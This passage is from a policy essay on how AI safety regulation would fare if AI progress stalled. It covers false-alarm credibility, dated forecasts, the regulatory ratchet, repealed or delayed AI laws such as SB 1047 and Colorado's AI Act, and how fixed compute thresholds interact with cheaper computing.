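The two cases looked the same to the public, because a successful precaution and a needless one both end with no disaster. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a danger is real, and knows that the preparations will certainly stop it if it is. If no disaster happens, their estimate should stay at 50%, because none would have happened either way. If the preparations had only a 50% chance of working, the lack of a disaster should lower the estimate to 33%.

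When a predicted harm doesn't occur, people need other evidence to tell whether the precaution worked or was unnecessary. For swine flu, that evidence suggests the vaccination program was unnecessary. The virus had not spread for months before anyone was vaccinated, and it didn't spread in countries that vaccinated nobody, so the vaccine can't have stopped it. Developing a vaccine may still have been sensible, but the government could have stored it and waited for a second outbreak before giving it to millions of people.

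Programmers found and corrected faulty dates before 2000, so at least part of the Y2K danger was real. They also missed some, including one that made a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculate the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women. Countries such as Italy did much less to prepare, yet had few serious problems. They may have relied less on old computers or benefited from repairs that software companies had made elsewhere, but some of the richer countries' spending was probably unnecessary.

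In a true stall, AI safeguards would raise both kinds of question. Plans for models that nobody ever built would be like the swine flu program, since they could not have prevented anything. Filters on existing models would be more like the Y2K repairs, because ten years without an AI-assisted biological attack could mean that the filters worked or that nobody capable had tried. Developers could search their records for evidence comparable to a faulty date in Y2K code, such as a blocked request from someone whom the police later found with a pathogen. If they never published such cases, the public would have no reason to credit the filters.

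### What the AI warnings predicted

The best-known supposed false alarm about AI came in 2019, when OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released larger versions in stages and published the full model that November. Critics still mock the company for thinking GPT-2 too dangerous to release, as if it had feared the end of the world rather than this kind of misuse. The warning was early, since GPT-2 itself did little harm but later models made spam and fakes far easier to produce.

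The open letter of March 2023 asked developers to pause the training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked whether people should risk losing control of their civilization, but it gave no date for a catastrophe and did not say that GPT-4 would cause one. The developers didn't pause, and no catastrophe followed. This doesn't refute the letter, because a precaution can be sensible even if the harm it guards against never occurs. Still, many readers understandably took the call for an immediate halt to mean that the danger was close.

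Proposals for very strict rules can have the same effect. In 2023 The Future Society suggested that models trained with as few as 10²³ operations could pose an existential risk if seriously misaligned, and called for outside audits of them. Epoch AI estimates that Meta had already released a model trained with more than that, which anyone could download. The Future Society proposed the threshold as a precaution rather than a forecast, but the next proposal is easier to dismiss when ordinary models have passed the threshold without incident.

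Officials used the disappointment over GPT-5 in August 2025 against the people who had given warnings. According to Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, David Sacks said "The Doomer narratives were wrong". Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "effectively proven wrong". According to Transformer's *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025*, he wrote that December that "timelines keep expanding".

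This came too early to be a fair test, because the best-known dated forecast, a scenario called "AI 2027", still had more than a year to run. *Obsolete* reports on interviews with 20 people who work on AI safety and governance. Most had moved their estimates slightly later but were no less worried. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, said AGI within even 30 years would justify having many people work on the problem. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said the case had never depended on the danger being close.

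The officials' prediction soon failed. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes how the expected time to AGI shortened in early 2025, lengthened later that year and shortened again in early 2026, when many experts suddenly expected AI to start improving itself rapidly. According to Wennerberg, the AI Futures Project, which wrote "AI 2027", predicted in November that AI able to match a leading lab's researchers would probably arrive in 2027. Each revision may have been honest, but someone who follows only the headlines could reasonably wonder why experts keep changing their minds.

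The government's behavior in 2026 suggests that the cry-wolf effect on officials is limited. Less than a year after Sacks dismissed the warnings, Mythos led the White House to consider reviewing new models. But officials could already see what Mythos could do, so they didn't have to trust anyone's forecast. The reputation of the people giving a warning matters more when the danger can't be shown safely in advance.

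Some of the public distrust has little to do with failed predictions about AI risk. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, treats warnings of extinction as advertising and lists them beside Bill Gates's promise in 2004 to end spam within two years and Elon Musk's talk of people on Mars. The people who warn about AI did not make those promises, but they are in the same industry as people who did. Jones also counts Hubinger's ten-year estimate as a false alarm, only weeks after it became news. When Wennerberg asked at a book talk why critics of data centers don't work with people who fear extinction, the audience laughed. Better forecasting alone would probably not persuade that audience.

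### Safeguards without a date

A government can keep safeguards without predicting when a catastrophe will come. SB 53 gives no date for one, and safety frameworks depend on what models can do rather than on dates. If AI progress had stalled, a company would have spent money on plans it didn't need, but it would not have made a false prediction. A dated forecast such as "AI 2027", however, would have been visibly wrong by the end of 2027, and its critics would have quoted it for a long time afterwards.

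Climate campaigners have had the same problem. David Rode and Paul Fischbeck of Carnegie Mellon University argue that apocalyptic forecasts can be counterproductive, partly because people only ever see them fail. Rode explains in *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021) that if such a forecast came true, nobody would be able to credit the forecaster.

In 2023, Ó hÉigeartaigh advised saying plainly that nobody knows when AI will become dangerous enough to cause a disaster, that it could well take more than ten years, and that some of the work has to start now anyway. If progress stalled, this message would hold up much better than a claim that disaster was two years away, and it would be easier to defend to a legislator who asked after five years why no disaster had happened.

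But listeners also have good reason to discount vague warnings, because nobody can check a forecast that has no date and a bad forecaster can repeat it forever. Researchers who publish probabilities for particular years let others judge their forecasts. They can avoid some of the damage from false alarms by stating the chance that nothing will happen as prominently as the chance that something will. Shlegeris put the chance of nothing happening at 80%, though that figure is less newsworthy.

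A warning with a specific date also draws attention that a warning about the next thirty years rarely gets. Without the urgent language of 2023, some of the present safeguards might have arrived later or not at all. If AI progress had truly stalled, that would have saved some money, and the experts would have kept more of their credibility for warning about dangers that existing models could still cause.

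## Whether unneeded rules would be removed

A rule that costs little each year can still become expensive if it stays in force for decades after anyone needs it. Suppose a developer spends $30 million a year on compliance during a stall, as in the earlier example of a company that has cut its yearly expenses to $7 billion. Three years of this would cost $90 million and thirty years $900 million. Economists discount later spending, because money that a company doesn't need yet can earn a return in the meantime. At a discount rate r, the present value of a yearly cost A over n years is:

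A × [1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ] ÷ r

| Discount rate | Cost over 3 years | Cost over 30 years | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $90 million | $900 million | 10 |
| 2% | $87 million | $672 million | 7.8 |
| 5% | $82 million | $461 million | 5.6 |
| 10% | $75 million | $283 million | 3.8 |

At 5%, keeping the rules for thirty years instead of three would cost this developer about $380 million more. The developer could afford that, but the money would be wasted if the rules no longer had a purpose.

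The same calculation applies to a company's own safeguards, but the company can end those itself. Under California's law, it would only have to revise its safety framework and publish its reasons within 30 days. Repealing a law requires a legislature to act, and legislators may not want to revisit the subject.

### The case for a regulatory ratchet

The regulatory ratchet is the tendency of governments to add rules more easily than they remove them. Legislators add new rules to the old ones after a disaster or scandal, but a year without one rarely leads anyone to remove a rule. By 2012 the Code of Federal Regulations, which contains the rules of American federal agencies, had more than 170,000 pages. *The Regulatory Ratchet* (Lee, 2019) argues that health care regulation leads to more regulation.

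A politician who repeals a safety rule gets little credit if nothing goes wrong and a lot of blame if something does. In a stall, nobody could prove that AI progress had ended for good, so politicians would feel safer leaving the rules alone.

In a 2016 working paper on 22 American industries, Bentley Coffey, Patrick McLaughlin and Pietro Peretto estimated that the growth of federal regulation after 1980 reduced annual economic growth by about 0.8 percentage points, and that the economy would have been about 25% larger in 2012 if regulation had stayed at its 1980 level. The Regulatory Review's *Considering Cumulative Regulatory Costs in Economic Analysis* (2019) describes the weaknesses of an older study that inferred total costs from a general index of regulation, then gives the 2016 paper as an example of newer methods.

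The newer method measures regulation by counting words such as "shall" and "must", so a rule requiring a trivial form can count as much as an expensive ban. It also leaves out benefits that don't appear in GDP, such as longer lives.

Goldschlag and Tabarrok (2018), in *Is regulation to blame for the decline in American entrepreneurship?*, used the same kind of data but found that rising federal regulation could not explain the long decline in the rates at which new businesses open and jobs appear and disappear. Both results could be right, since regulation might discourage existing companies from investing without stopping people from starting new ones.

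Even the larger estimate is of very little use for judging frontier safeguards, because they are a tiny addition to all those pages. The ratchet is relevant here mainly because it gives us a reason to expect rules to last.

Attempts to reverse the accumulation of rules have had mixed results. In January 2017 President Trump ordered agencies to repeal two regulations for every new one. New regulation fell to historic lows, but *The Impossibility of Legislative Regulatory Reform* warns that the order may not have been the cause. Issuing fewer new rules also leaves the old ones in place. President Biden revoked the order on his first day in office.

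Slow removal can be useful. Nielson (2023) argues that the procedures that delay federal agencies also make their rules "sticky", which can be valuable because people can rely on a rule that an agency can't quickly change. Early in a stall, stickiness would protect safeguards from a government that wanted to scrap them after one year without progress, but twenty years later it would also preserve rules that nobody needed. This applies mainly to agency rules, such as those New York's new office may write, since an executive order can be revoked in a day.

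### AI rules already dropped or delayed

AI regulation has not only tightened over its short history. Governments have blocked, revoked, replaced or postponed several major rules within about two years, while AI capabilities were still rising.

| Rule | What happened | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024 | Never became law; the narrower SB 53 is in force |
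| President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 | Still revoked; a voluntary framework for early model access dates from June 2026 |
| Colorado AI Act of 2024 | The state repealed and replaced it on 14 May 2026 | Never took effect; the replacement is due on 1 January 2027 |
| EU duties for high-risk AI systems | The EU postponed them in July 2026 | Due on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |

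Colorado replaced its AI law only weeks before it was due to take effect on 30 June, according to Morrison Foerster (2026). The replacement drops some duties but still covers automated decisions about consumers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) noted in May that a legal challenge by xAI could delay it.

According to Garrigues, the new EU dates are December 2027 for uses such as education and employment and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, cites late technical standards and a heavier burden than expected as reasons. It also weakens the duty to train staff in AI, which now requires supporting their learning rather than ensuring that they understand it.

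But the same regulation bans AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, so a law meant to simplify the rules also added one. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the changes more cosmetic than real and thinks the EU has mostly gained time.

These cases are weaker evidence about a stall than they look. Only Biden's order had taken effect, and a rule is much easier to stop before companies have hired people to comply with it. The Colorado and high-risk EU rules also covered a wide range of businesses and had little to do with catastrophic risk. Steptoe says the EU amendments neither suspend nor defer the obligations on general-purpose models, which include the EU's frontier duties.

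Some abandoned ideas also came back. According to the California State Assembly analysis, Newsom convened a working group after vetoing SB 1047, and its recommendations became the basis of SB 53. That law left out SB 1047's yearly outside audits, but Illinois later adopted a similar requirement. If this pattern continued, states would keep some rules longer than needed and revive others they had dropped.

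Frontier laws might last longer than Colorado's did because they affect so few companies. A rule on hiring software affects thousands of employers, who complain to their legislators. The few developers that frontier laws cover can afford excellent lobbyists, but a company that spends 0.4% of its budget on compliance may lobby on more urgent issues instead.

### Fixed thresholds when computing gets cheaper

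In a stall, rules based on a fixed compute threshold would also cover more companies as computing gets cheaper, even if those companies' models are no more dangerous than those already on the market. The investor Guido Appenzeller warned of this effect, calling it a "time bomb."

Suppose it costs $60 million today to rent the chips for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, and $6 million for one of 10²⁵. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects that the computing power a dollar buys will grow about 1.3-fold a year. At that rate, after ten years the larger run would cost about $4.4 million and the smaller one about $440,000, which many universities and mid-sized companies could afford.

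*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will exceed each threshold. It projects the total computing power used for AI, estimates how much will go to training, and divides that among models of different sizes according to the pattern of 2017–2023. The median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above 10²⁵ operations (90% range: 103 to 306) and 81 above 10²⁶ (45 to 148). These figures are running totals of models released, not the number in use at one time, and they include some models that the laws may not cover, such as those available only in China.

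The forecast is hard to check against what has happened so far because outsiders disagree on how many models exceed the thresholds today. Kumar and Manning expected 3 to 11 models above 10²⁶ by the end of 2025, and CSIS counted three in May 2026. For the lower threshold, CSIS's figures imply about 18 models, but Epoch AI had already identified 33 by mid-2025 and listed 22 more that might qualify.

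A stall would invalidate several of the forecast's assumptions. The most important is that computing power for AI grows about 4.1-fold a year, a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3. The lower estimate combines 1.35-fold growth in the stock of chips, 1.65-fold growth in their efficiency and 1.5-fold growth in the share of their computing power used for AI. If the best models stopped improving, investors would have less reason to pay for so many new chips, but chips could still get more efficient. Efficiency gains alone would raise computing power about 7-fold in four years, compared with more than 280-fold at the rate Kumar and Manning assume.

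They also assume that 40% of computing goes to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. In a stall, developers would probably train less and use more of their chips to serve customers. They would also have little reason to keep increasing the size of their largest training runs, so the 2028 figures would probably be too high.

In Epoch AI's conservative scenario, AI progress falls short of expectations and investment levels off once companies finish the clusters they are already building. Even then, the number of notable models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations reaches 61 by 2030, compared with 235 if earlier trends continue. This is the closest published forecast to a stall, but it doesn't describe a true stall, since some training runs still exceed 10²⁸ operations in 2029.

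Better training methods would instead leave some capable models outside the rules. Epoch AI cites estimates that these methods reduce the computing needed for a given capability by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 each year. At the slower rate, after four years a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations using less than 10²⁵, which is below both California's threshold and the EU's.

Kumar and Manning also consider a threshold that moves with the largest model. In their median forecast, about 14 to 16 new models a year use at least a tenth as much training computing as the largest, as long as training runs keep growing. In a stall, the largest run might stop growing. The threshold would then stop moving too, and cheaper computing would bring more companies over it, as it would with a fixed threshold.

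### Who would pay in Europe and in California

The EU's threshold applies regardless of a company's revenue. Ten years from now, a small company might spend $440,000 on computing to train a model with 10²⁵ FLOP and then face the systemic-risk duties, which The Future Society estimates would cost about €1 million for a model of that size. Complying would cost more than twice as much as the training run. To avoid this, the company might well train a slightly smaller model or not offer its model in Europe.

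In California, the same company would have no duties until it passed 10²⁶ operations. Even then, most of SB 53's obligations would not apply if its revenue was below $500 million, though Latham & Watkins notes that the revenue of affiliates counts too. Inflation would weaken this exemption if the legislature never raised the revenue threshold, because at 3% a year $500 million will be worth about $206 million in today's money after thirty years. But the exemption would still cover most of the companies that cheaper computing brought over the 10²⁶ threshold.

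This difference could matter more than how long each law lasts. Suppose a rule without a revenue floor covers five developers at first, and the number grows by 10% a year. If each developer pays the same amount, then at a 5% discount rate, thirty years of the rule would cost about four times as much as if the number had stayed at five. The actual increase would probably be less, because newcomers would probably be smaller and pay less, but cheaper computing could still bring more developers under an old rule and raise its total cost every year.

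### Ways to adjust the thresholds

The European Commission can raise or lower its threshold without a new law by adopting a delegated act. This changes details of an existing law and takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. The Act, whose amended text appears in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change, and both reasons would apply in a stall.

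A provider can also argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk despite crossing the threshold. This should be easier in a stall if the model is clearly weaker than the best ones. The provider of a model that matched them would have a poor case, because a dangerous ability doesn't become safe after years on the market. Deciding cases individually would also take much longer than raising the threshold. If the providers of 165 models all objected and each objection took an official one month, the work would take one person nearly 14 years.

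The European Commission could not simply raise the AI Act's compute threshold above every model that had become cheap to train, since some of those models might still help with a cyberattack. It would do better to rely more on capability tests, which the Act already allows. Those tests would also be easier to maintain in a stall, because new models would no longer make them too easy every few months.

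California's process is slower because its Department of Technology, which reviews the law's definitions every year, can only recommend changes to the legislature. Earlier drafts would have let the attorney general update the definitions directly, but lawmakers removed this power, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. A recommendation to narrow the law could therefore go unadopted for years, especially if AI were no longer in the news.

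None of these powers would end a duty that had become pointless for every developer. A legislature could instead give the law an expiry date, so that keeping it required a vote. At a 5% discount rate, a law that cost a developer $30 million a year would cost $152 million if it expired after six years, compared with $461 million over thirty years. An expiry date on the whole law would also end incident reporting and whistleblower protection, which would still be useful in a stall. Lawmakers could avoid this by putting an expiry date only on the duties meant for stronger models.
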